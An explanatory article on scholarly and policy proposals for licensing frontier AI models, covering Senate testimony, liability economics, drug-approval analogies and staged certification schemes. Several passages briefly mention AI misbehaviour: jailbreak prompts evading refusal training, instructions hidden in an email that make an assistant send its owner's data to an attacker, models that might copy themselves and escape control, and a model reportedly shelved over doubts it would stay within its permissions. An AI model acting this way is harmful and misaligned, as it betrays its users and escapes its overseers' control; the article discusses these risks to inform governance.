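# Licensing frontier AI models: what governance scholars propose and dispute

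## What a license is and how the debate began

Licensing frontier AI models would require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI systems. Legal scholars sketched the idea in the 2010s, with self-driving cars and medical software in mind. It reached the US Congress in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Within four weeks of each other, the head of a large research organization and the chief executive of OpenAI asked senators for a licensing regime. Supporters compare the most capable models with drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which nobody may sell or operate without approval. Critics doubt that a government agency could judge such models well, and many expect a license to protect the companies that already hold one.

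A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest capability of its time and might be able to cause severe harm. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) did much to establish the term in policy debates with *Frontier AI Regulation*. They chose the words "could possess dangerous capabilities" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A program that only predicts toxic molecules falls outside their definition, however dangerous, because it is narrow.

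Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model; 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so it is a convenient way to decide which models a rule covers. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The developer cannot recall copies once they have been downloaded.

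### One release under five legal tools

If the law requires a license to release an AI model, the company must apply, submit the evidence the law calls for, and wait for government approval. Releasing the model without approval is illegal. Approval usually comes with conditions, and the government can revoke it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a mostly Stanford group of lawyers and computer scientists, similarly defines licensing as authorization for an activity that the law otherwise prohibits.

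In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler calls a license "an act of exclusion." As chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, Wheeler oversaw more than three million radio licenses. He traces licensing to a 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a license for transfers of crown land, and to a 1552 act of Parliament, which required one for alehouses. The alehouse keeper gained a right to trade that others lacked and in return became responsible for how customers behaved on the premises.

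How much an applicant must prove varies widely. A vaccine maker sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies and its draft label, and may have to let inspectors into the factory. For exports of sensitive goods, the agency decides case by case and has more discretion. Members of the public can comment on license applications for commercial nuclear reactors or take part in hearings.

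Disclosure requires much less of the company. It publishes the required information, perhaps a description of the training data, the test results and the known weaknesses, and releases the model on the day it planned, without an official having to approve the document. Guha and colleagues point out that disclosure is cheap to set up, since the agency only specifies the information and the company collects it. Checking whether the published information is true costs more.

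Under registration, a company gives the government its name and details of the model's size, design and training, whether or not that information becomes public. The company can then go ahead without waiting for a decision. Failing to register is still illegal, and most of the registration proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed would ban the use of unregistered models.

An audit adds an examiner, who compares the company's model or records with a standard and writes a report. How much trust the report deserves depends on whether the examiner works for the company, a customer, or an independent body. The law that ordered the audit determines whether a bad result stops the release. The standard also has to be set before the audit can take place. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but it postponed enforcement twice after receiving many comments and questions about what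 the audits involved.

Liability applies only after something goes wrong. A company can release a model without telling anybody, but if the model injures someone, the victim can sue and a court may order compensation. Supporters expect the prospect of paying to make companies careful beforehand. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), Senator Lindsey Graham asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether a person harmed by the company's tool could sue. Altman first said the question lay beyond "my area of legal expertise", then agreed that companies should carry clear responsibility. Graham later illustrated the principle with the example of a ladder, whose makers can be sued if it fails. Liability is harder to assign when one company develops the model and another builds a product on it, and Guha and colleagues see no obvious way to divide it between them.

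Real laws mix these tools, and the names they use can mislead. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs each product's costs and benefits before approving it, so the registration works as a license. All medical device makers register with the FDA, but only makers of riskier devices face further controls, such as approval before sale. A disclosure duty can even keep small developers out of the market if they can't afford to comply. If the company in the example must wait for the government's answer before going ahead, it faces a license, whatever the statute calls it.

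By that test, no country appears to have had a statutory license for frontier models themselves by December 2026. The US government restricted some model releases that year, which several analysts called licensing in practice, but no statute required developers to obtain a license. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission, which is a form of registration. Licenses for particular uses of AI are much older. The FDA approved its first medical device with machine learning in 1995 and had approved more than 500 by October 2022.

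China comes closest to requiring a license. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Although this is officially a filing, in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, which makes it closer to a license than to registration. It still differs from most Western proposals. The requirement applies to services for the public in China, so a company that uses a powerful model only internally does not need to file. The assessment also deals largely with prohibited content, while the Western proposals focus on weapons or loss of control.

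### From drug approval to the Senate

The best-known early proposal was *An FDA for Algorithms* by Tutt (2017), a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity. It drew on Ryan Calo's 2014 case for a Federal Robotics Commission, though Tutt thought regulation should target algorithms rather than robots. Tutt began with the problem that engineers often cannot predict or explain the failures of a system that learns its own rules. For example, while beating two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", and its makers could only guess why. Tutt expected similar systems to drive cars, help with surgery and run power grids, where failures could hurt people.

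Tutt concluded that criminal law and lawsuits would be "no match" for the problem and that certain classes of new algorithms should need approval before sale. The applicant would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse. Approval was the strictest power Tutt described. The agency could also sort algorithms by complexity, set performance standards, or only require disclosure.

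A driving system has a clearer "intended use" than a chatbot does. Guha and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no single task for a regulator to test, so Tutt's idea is harder to apply to the models that revived interest in it in 2023.

Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that does much of its research for US security agencies, testified to a Senate subcommittee on April 19, 2023. His written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), recommends a form of registration in which companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models to the government, with suggested cutoffs of 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters. It does not call for licensing models, and mentions licensing only for chip exports. The opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the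 State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes the same approach.

Later in the hearing, Matheny went further, saying, "I think we need a licensing regime, a governance system of guardrails," according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. In the longer quotation in Anderljung and colleagues, Matheny wanted to keep tools above a certain size and capability from being "freely shared around the world", including with competitors of the United States, and wanted security guarantees before the tools were deployed. So one of the first prominent calls for an AI license was partly aimed at open-weight models.

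Altman's turn came on May 16, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Graham observed that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman named three:

- a licensing agency for every project beyond a set level of capability, with the power to revoke a license;
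- safety standards with tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
- independent audits of whether a model meets those standards.

The other two witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted an FDA-style safety review before any system reached about 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses, enforced by existing regulators. Asked whether these tools should require a license, she conceded that some of them "potentially" should.

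Altman also limited his proposal to future AI. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, he replied that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for when the technology approaches artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, he did not give a date for when licensing should begin.

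In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and 23 co-authors published the first of these proposals to work through the options in detail, including licenses for deployment and possibly for development. They thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities and where other approaches looked inadequate, and that applying it to the models of the time might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for general readers by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, lists whether a license is "both warranted and feasible right now" among its open questions.

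Objections to licensing began before the paper appeared. In the week of Altman's testimony, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said the licensing proposal was not "ready for prime time". In June the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that falling training costs would make licensing ineffective and that trying to impose it would concentrate the market. In July Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded to the licensing proposals with a long essay on the danger of concentrating power. The Anderljung paper's acknowledgments list him among the people who gave feedback.

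Most of these critics still wanted some rules. The following February, Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because he supported the standards and the agency but not the license. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* took the drug-approval model seriously but warned that it could decay into "check-box certification" and let industry capture the regulator.

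### Who the scholars are

In this debate, "scholar" loosely covers law professors and computer scientists at universities, think tank staff, former officials such as Wheeler, and company employees who publish research. Their employers matter because a license would affect the employers' business. A large developer might gain from a rule that keeps rivals out, and a company that gives its models away might have to abandon that strategy.

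Eight of the Anderljung paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by anyone's employer. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias toward industry and called the suspicion "healthy". Guha and colleagues attributed the paper's licensing proposals to "OpenAI researchers", although Anderljung worked elsewhere and most of the authors had no tie to the company.

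Critics of licensing have industry connections too. Brookings, which published Wheeler's essay, discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors, though Anton Korinek, one of the lead authors on the pro-licensing side, also listed Brookings as an affiliation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported on June 19 that OpenAI had hired Dean Ball, a leading critic of licensing and the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team. A Chinese-language report, Xu (2026), in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, gives July 6 as his starting date. In August, a profile by a watchdog group, Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), also listed a non-resident fellowship for Ball at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball made his arguments against licensing before that summer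 as a think-tank writer, and his later ones as an employee of a company that would have to apply for a license.

The scholars also don't divide neatly into two camps. Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor who also listed OpenAI as an affiliation, signed the 2023 Anderljung paper and in the same month proposed a national registry for large models, a lighter measure than a license. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote the registry proposal with Hadfield and was also part of the Stanford group that found practical problems with both registration and licensing. Sara Hooker, of Cohere's research lab, signed the Anderljung paper and a year later published a critique of compute thresholds, which many licensing proposals use to decide which models are covered.

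## Why ask permission first: the argument from drugs, aircraft and uninsurable harm

Lawyers call liability and fines ex post rules because they apply after a harm or a breach. A licensing requirement is an ex ante rule, which applies before an activity begins. It is about as strict as an ex ante rule can get without becoming a ban, so its supporters have to show why fines and lawsuits would not be enough.

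Anderljung and colleagues, in a passage reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), list air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking among the industries where licensing is common. They also cite a January 2022 US poll in which 52 percent of respondents wanted a regulator to approve certain AI systems in advance. But licensing in industries so different from AI does not show that AI needs it. Their case for licensing AI rests on three problems with frontier models: dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly, released models are hard to control, and models spread fast.

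### Why waiting for harm may be too late

A language model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and acknowledge a debate about how to interpret these jumps. Abilities can also grow after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and adding a calculator or a search engine can let a model do more. So a company could release a model in good faith and learn months later that it helps amateurs make weapons.

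A model is hard to control even when its developer knows about the danger. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the training. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant that reads it sends its owner's data to the attacker. And some misuse looks like ordinary use. A propagandist writing disinformation needs the same copywriting skill as a company writing an internal newsletter, and the developer cannot tell during training which purpose the skill will serve.

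Models spread because they cost far less to run than to train, so many more people can misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. The next month Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Thieves could also take a model before its developer releases it. Once a model has spread, a court can punish whoever was careless but can't retrieve the copies.

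If all this is right, release is the last point at which a government can reliably prevent the harm. Anderljung and colleagues compare holding back a model to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. The comparison also suggests that refusing a license to one company would mostly buy time, since other developers commonly reproduced new results within one or two years.

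Unexpected abilities also count against licensing, because an examiner who tests a model before release may miss them too. Anderljung and colleagues themselves cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who thinks that some of a model's abilities only come to light after a very large number of people have used it. They therefore treat permission as one checkpoint among several, and want companies to keep monitoring a model after release and to repeat the risk assessment when they learn something important.

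### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The economics of accidents offers a more general way to choose between regulating an activity in advance and imposing liability after harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations: whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it caused, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

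A manufacturer usually understands its product better than an official does, which is a reason to prefer liability to licensing, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to use what it knows. AI developers have the same advantage over a government agency, although they may not know what their own models can do. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts only get involved after an accident, while an agency has to examine every application, including those for harmless models. With only a handful of frontier developers, the cost of reviewing applications might be modest.

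The chance that a developer could escape a lawsuit is a reason to favor regulation. The AI Now Institute considers it hard to establish who is liable for harm from AI and to prove what caused it. For example, criminals might use an open-weight model on their own computers to write a program that shuts down a hospital. To win a lawsuit against the developer, the hospital would have to find out that an AI wrote the program, identify the model, and show that its developer had done something wrong.

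But the strongest argument for regulation is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Economists call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount it legally owes, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) points out that companies as well as individuals can be judgment proof. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that the developer has assets of $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, because it can never pay more than it owns. In general, if *p* is the probability of the accident, *H* the harm and *A* the developer's assets, society expects to lose *p* × *H*, while the developer expects to pay *p* times whichever of *H* and *A* is smaller.

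Shavell (2005) showed that people in this position take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often, and expected many of the results to hold for companies. Suppose a safeguard costing $300 million would halve the probability of the accident. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but save the developer only $50 million in expected payments, so the developer would not buy it. If the release would bring in $400 million of profit, the developer would still be $300 million ahead after its expected payments. For society as a whole, the release's expected harm would exceed its benefits unless customers gained much more than they paid.

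This argument for a license would not apply if the worst possible accident cost $50 billion, because the developer could pay for all of it. The argument also depends on the 0.1% estimate. Somebody who thinks the real probability is a thousand times smaller would put the expected harm at $1 million, which might be less than the cost of a serious review. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this probability, so people who agree about the economics can still disagree about whether AI needs a license.

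*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both together generally has an advantage. In the model, regulators make mistakes because their information is imperfect, and liability gives too weak an incentive because injurers may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

### Near misses and compulsory insurance

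Some supporters of liability think courts could deal with harm too large for a company to pay for. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. A near miss is an accident that the company can pay for but that could easily have become a catastrophe. The court would order the company to pay for both the damage it did and the much larger risk it took.

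Damages for near misses can work in the example above. The developer expects to pay $100 million when it ought to expect to pay $1 billion, so these damages have to raise its expected payment by $900 million. If the release has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, an award of $9 billion would be enough, and the developer could afford it. If the chance is only 0.9%, the award would have to be $100 billion, which is everything the developer owns. For the developer to be able to pay a large enough award, near misses therefore have to be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. Victims also have to detect them and win in court.

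It is unclear whether AI accidents would follow this pattern. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, the first serious accident might also be the worst. The measures that prevent near misses would also have to prevent catastrophes. Otherwise, a company could save a lot of money by cheaply eliminating the small, visible accidents while leaving the main danger in place. A court would also have to estimate how close an accident came to being a catastrophe. A licensing agency would have to make roughly the same estimate in advance, though the court would have a real accident to study.

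Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims. If the developer had to carry $50 billion of insurance, victims could collect up to $150 billion, and the expected payment would rise to $150 million, still only 15% of the expected harm. Full coverage would take a $900 billion policy. An insurer would also need a way to set the price. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that whole industries model hurricane and tornado damage for disaster insurance, but there is no comparable body of knowledge for AI.

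Insurance would still be useful for smaller accidents, and an insurer with its own money at stake might inspect a developer more carefully than an official would. But requiring a developer to find an insurer before it releases a model is much like requiring a license. The insurer would act as the examiner, and it would only be concerned with losses up to the policy's limit.

These proposals do not rule out licensing. Carpenter and Ezell cite Weil's work, among other writings, to support the idea that the most catastrophic risks may need stricter regulation from the start. Drug companies need approval to sell a drug, and patients can still sue them afterwards. Those lawsuits can reveal evidence that the approval process missed.

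### What drug approval adds

Drug approval began as a response to disasters. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 allowed US officials to inspect drugs and take them off the market, but manufacturers of most drugs did not need permission to sell them. Then sulfanilamide elixir, a medicine, killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit proof of safety before marketing a drug. The FDA later refused to approve thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it. In 1962 Congress added a requirement to prove that a drug works.

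A company tests a new drug on animals, then on a small number of healthy people to look for toxic effects, and then on patients to find out whether it is safe and effective. It sends the results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug and can demand further studies afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" when a regulator both makes a company run tests and uses the results to decide what the company may do next. Other rules do only one of these. A government can demand tests without having the power to stop a release, or it can demand a form and a fee without learning anything about the product.

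If nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, ex post rules leave it on the market until somebody proves harm, while an approval requirement keeps it off until its maker proves that it is safe enough. According to the AI Now Institute, ex post enforcement on AI in the United States often starts with a newspaper story, a whistleblower or an outside researcher, and often comes too late to repair the damage. The institute adds that people who cannot attract public attention are less likely to get any remedy. For similar reasons, the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed in 2024 that high-risk AI should require a license, and that developers should have to justify their systems before using them.

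More surprisingly, requiring approval also produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. To sell a drug, a company usually has to give the FDA stronger evidence than it would have demanded of itself, so it runs more tests. This matters for Shavell's question about who knows more, because an AI agency might start out knowing less than the developers and still leave everybody better informed.

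Approval also gives companies a continuing reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers release new models often, so the same incentive might work on them. Fines do less, because large technology companies can treat them as a business expense.

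The FDA's record shows how much influence a regulator loses once it has approved a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26 and submitted another 8 for review. This supports the case for getting questions answered before a product is sold, and it gives reason to doubt that monitoring after release will catch whatever the first tests missed.

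Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, applied the drug model to general-purpose models in a 2023 report, *Safe before sale*. They admired the FDA because its oversight runs "from pre-design through to post-market monitoring" rather than resting on a single decision. The AI Now Institute was more cautious, taking no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thought the FDA's approach suited particular applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. Tutt's proposal had the same problem, because a chatbot has no single task to test and its maker seldom makes a specific claim that a regulator could check. For the underlying models, AI Now suggested looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and requiring clear documentation as a minimum.

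### Where frontier models differ from drugs

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell, also at Harvard, have examined the comparison in the most detail. They say drug approval is possible because the regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it, and knows most of the ways a drug can go wrong and how to measure them. The regulator can also see that companies are carrying out tests, and a company would find it hard to develop and sell a drug in secret. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

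Defining the product is the most basic difficulty. A drug is a particular molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about the same thing. A model can change whenever a customer trains it further or connects it to other software, and either step can make it more dangerous. The agency would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval, and whether evidence about one model applies to a similar one. People also have more reason to steal an unapproved model than an unapproved drug.

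Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can describe the possible harms well enough. Drug reviewers, for example, know to look for liver damage, and they have standard ways to measure it and trials large enough to estimate how often it happens. With AI, people may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the financial stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the strictest rule because somebody has imagined the end of the world. A sensible assessment would consider how people would respond to the danger.

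This objection is serious, but it also applies to the alternatives. Insurers need probabilities to set prices, and courts would need them to calculate damages for near misses. An agency facing the same uncertainty can at least order more tests before it decides.

AI also differs from drugs in how far its harm can spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, as "highly diffusive and contagious". A model that one country approves carelessly, or never examines, could cause damage in many others. Developers might also move to places with weaker rules. Common international standards would therefore matter much more for AI than for medicines, and a national licensing agency could not manage the risks alone.

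Finally, many actors help put an AI system into use. One company trains the model, another adapts it and decides on the safeguards, and a third may sell the product. The later companies can change the risk, yet they usually have less money and expertise for testing and know less about the model. If the model is open-weight, the regulator may not know who they are. After the FDA checks a drug, others check it too, including the doctors who prescribe it and the insurers who pay for it, but AI has few equivalents so far.

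Carpenter and Ezell consider the two greatest of these obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing rules about testing and development, and the poor match between AI testing and the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with. They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation might not exist yet, but explicitly decline to call it impossible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators might notice an unreported training run, and high costs might keep the number of developers small enough to supervise.

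They recommend that governments experiment with lighter rules first, such as registration and reporting, find out which definitions and tests work, and add stricter powers later. Drug regulation developed in roughly this way. The FDA now approves many drugs based on early indicators, such as a shrinking tumor, that researchers needed decades to identify and still argue about. International competition did not always weaken the rules. Europe had looser drug approval than the United States for a long time and then moved toward the American standard. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a government could try part of the approval model without committing to all of it.

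Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst accidents may be hard to recover from, which is the weakness of this approach. Congress learned from sulfanilamide and thalidomide after people had died. Supporters of a license for frontier models want one because they fear an accident too large to learn from in this way.

### What recent advocates would require

The newer proposals require permission first but differ on who must get it. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. She thinks governments lack the speed and expertise to solve the problem alone and that lawsuits against technology companies have rarely succeeded. Engineers would need a license to practice, and their profession would write technical and ethical standards for each field and discipline its own members, much as the medical profession does. This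 could supply the professional check that Carpenter and Ezell find missing in AI. But a license to practice does not by itself require anyone to test a particular model, so it would produce less of the evidence that makes drug approval valuable.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in which the product itself would need approval (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said on a podcast that a drug company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which costs around $1 billion, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement. Developers would gather evidence that a model is safe, and independent assessors would examine it before release, according to another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).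 Hinton had heard the idea at a private briefing for US senators. He does not want to stop AI development, and compares regulation to a steering wheel.

凤凰网 reported that by the time of the interview, OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. The episode supports Hinton's belief that testing before release can find real problems. But no statute required OpenAI to hold the model back, so critics of licensing could cite the episode in favor of leaving the decision to developers. An approval system would matter most when a company saw the same results and wanted to release the model anyway.

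A week after the interview, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In their open letter, they also called for AI security breaches to be made public. An international regulator would address Carpenter and Ezell's concern about risks that cross borders, but it would need cooperation from the countries where the developers work.

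Hinton and the two Harvard researchers differ most on timing. On the podcast, Hinton guessed that one or two years remained before the situation became much worse, though he stressed that this was only a guess. The United States took 32 years to move from its first general drug law to requiring approval before sale, and another 24 to require proof that a drug works.

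## What would be licensed, and at what stage

A government could require a license when a frontier developer secures a large data center, trains a model, lets its own staff use the model, or sells access to it. It could also license the company instead of its individual models. A license required only for release would come too late to prevent theft of the model during training, but regulators would have to decide whether to grant a training license before anyone knows what the model can do.

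### Standards before licenses

Anderljung and colleagues put licensing last in a sequence of steps. Governments would first support the creation of safety standards, because an agency needs standards to check license applications against. AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would write the standards together, building on practices that companies had already tried.

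Governments would also need to find out who is training which models. Companies could report this voluntarily or under a legal duty, auditors could check their practices, and the law could protect employees who tell the regulator about a danger. Such reports would be valuable to spies and competitors, so the regulator should collect only the information it clearly needs and let few people see it.

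Enforcement comes last, and its mildest form is voluntary certification. A supervisory authority could go further by naming companies that break the standards, fining them or, in the worst cases, keeping them out of the market. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a company that ignores the regulator's explicit instructions and repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage.

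They would reserve licensing, their strictest option, for the highest-risk activities where other forms of regulation look inadequate. That inadequacy is hard to establish early on, because a government that has never fined an AI developer doesn't know whether fines would work. It would have to rely on theoretical arguments such as Shavell's.

### Why a license for release might not be enough

A deployment license would let a developer release a model widely once the developer had shown that it met the standards, and would last only as long as the developer continued to meet them. This is the closest equivalent to drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues think a development license may be needed as well, partly because thieves can steal a model before release.

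They also point out that employees and paid testers use models before public release. This can go on for some time, and some models may never be released publicly. If a company kept a model to itself and sold what the model produced, such as software or designs, a deployment license would never apply. A regulator that oversaw development would also learn about new models earlier, so it could update its rules faster.

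To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. These requirements cover the company's practices because there is no model to test yet. Anderljung and colleagues worry about the cost to new companies and suggest that the government could subsidize smaller ones.

Governments already require approval for some research. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights. People who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins have to register, follow handling rules and accept inspections, even if they only do research. But officials know why a particular pathogen is dangerous before a laboratory orders it, whereas a training run could produce a harmless model, so a development license would burden some projects that didn't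 need one.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues focus on development, writing that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. They say governments should also be ready to halt development if worrying abilities appear, and to require security that could withstand hackers working for a state.

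Being prepared to license models is a weaker demand than licensing today's models now. Bengio and colleagues want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability levels, and to relax if progress slows. This might make agreement easier, because someone who expects slow progress can accept a rule they think will rarely apply. But it is hard to know when a model has reached a given level. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so the rules would need large safety margins. They also recommend giving outside auditors access from the start of development, when there is still time to change course.

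*Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals on extinction risks, is stricter. Governments would prohibit AI development that uses more than a fixed amount of computing power. Below that cap but above a lower threshold, a company would have to show positive evidence of safety before carrying out certain kinds of dangerous development, a requirement that would work like a development license.

### One model and three licenses

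In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, describes separate licenses for the data center, the training run and the release. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

Suppose a company called Larch wants to train a model on chips it rents from a cloud provider. The provider already has a license for its data center, granted after it showed the agency that the hardware was secure and that outsiders would find it hard to break in. This license isn't tied to Larch's model, so the provider can also use it to serve other developers.

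In January, Larch applies for a license to train. It names the data center and commits to rules about who can access the model, how it will guard against disloyal employees and how often it will run tests. The agency approves the application in March. In June, a test shows that the half-trained model is much better than expected at finding flaws in software. If Larch needed a license only for release, the agency might not hear about this until the autumn.

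Training ends in August, and Larch applies to release the model. Smith would require Larch to show that it has evaluated the model rigorously, dealt with any problems and made sure the model behaves safely. The license could also require Larch to watch for dangerous requests and answers after release. The agency approves the release in October.

Smith doesn't insist on three licenses. A government could grant one license before development begins, with conditions on every later stage, or require a license only for release but make approval depend on how the company trained the model. Requiring only a release license would save Larch and its cloud provider a lot of paperwork, and Larch would still have a reason to train carefully. But if thieves copied the model in June, refusing a license in October would not undo the theft.

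### What happens if a model fails

Smith leaves open what the agency should do about a surprise like the one in June. *Certified Safe* (2024) is much more detailed. It adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft, and describes a similar, hypothetical agency for AI within the Department of Energy. A developer would need the agency's approval at each of several stages before continuing.

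| Stage | What the company provides | What the agency decides | What can happen if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of the training compute | Whether the model needs certification, normally if it will use more than 10^26 FLOP | The agency can include a smaller model that has an unusual design |
| Before training | The design, data, timetable, security plans and predictions of the model's abilities | Whether training can begin | The agency withholds permission if it cannot verify the plans |
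| During training | Test results at regular intervals and a plan for the final tests | Whether the model is developing as predicted, and what it must satisfy before release | The company revises its predictions and improves security, or the agency pauses training |
| After training | Test results and arguments that the model meets each requirement | Whether the company can release the model, and under what conditions | The company provides more evidence, changes the model or plans a more limited release |
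| After release | Incident reports and new tests | Whether the company is still following the conditions | The agency fines the company, or suspends or revokes the certificate |

The company would run most of the tests itself. The agency would observe some of them, repeat a sample and perhaps do its own, with full access to the trained model. *Certified Safe* suggests not telling the company which tests the agency will repeat. It cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road.

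Larch would have had to predict its model's abilities at several points during training. After the test in June, it would need to revise the later predictions and might have to improve its security. If the model was already among the best in the world a third of the way through training, the agency could order a pause. A company that underestimates its model therefore risks delays, while one that overestimates it has to pay for security it doesn't need. These incentives only help if developers can predict abilities accurately. If abilities appear suddenly, as Anderljung and colleagues fear, an honest company could face a pause for something nobody could have foreseen.

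A model that failed the final tests could still be released. Suppose Larch cannot show that its model will refuse to help with cyberattacks. It could train the model further, but would then have to repeat a large sample of the tests. It could instead release the model only to security companies it has vetted. The certificate would describe the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

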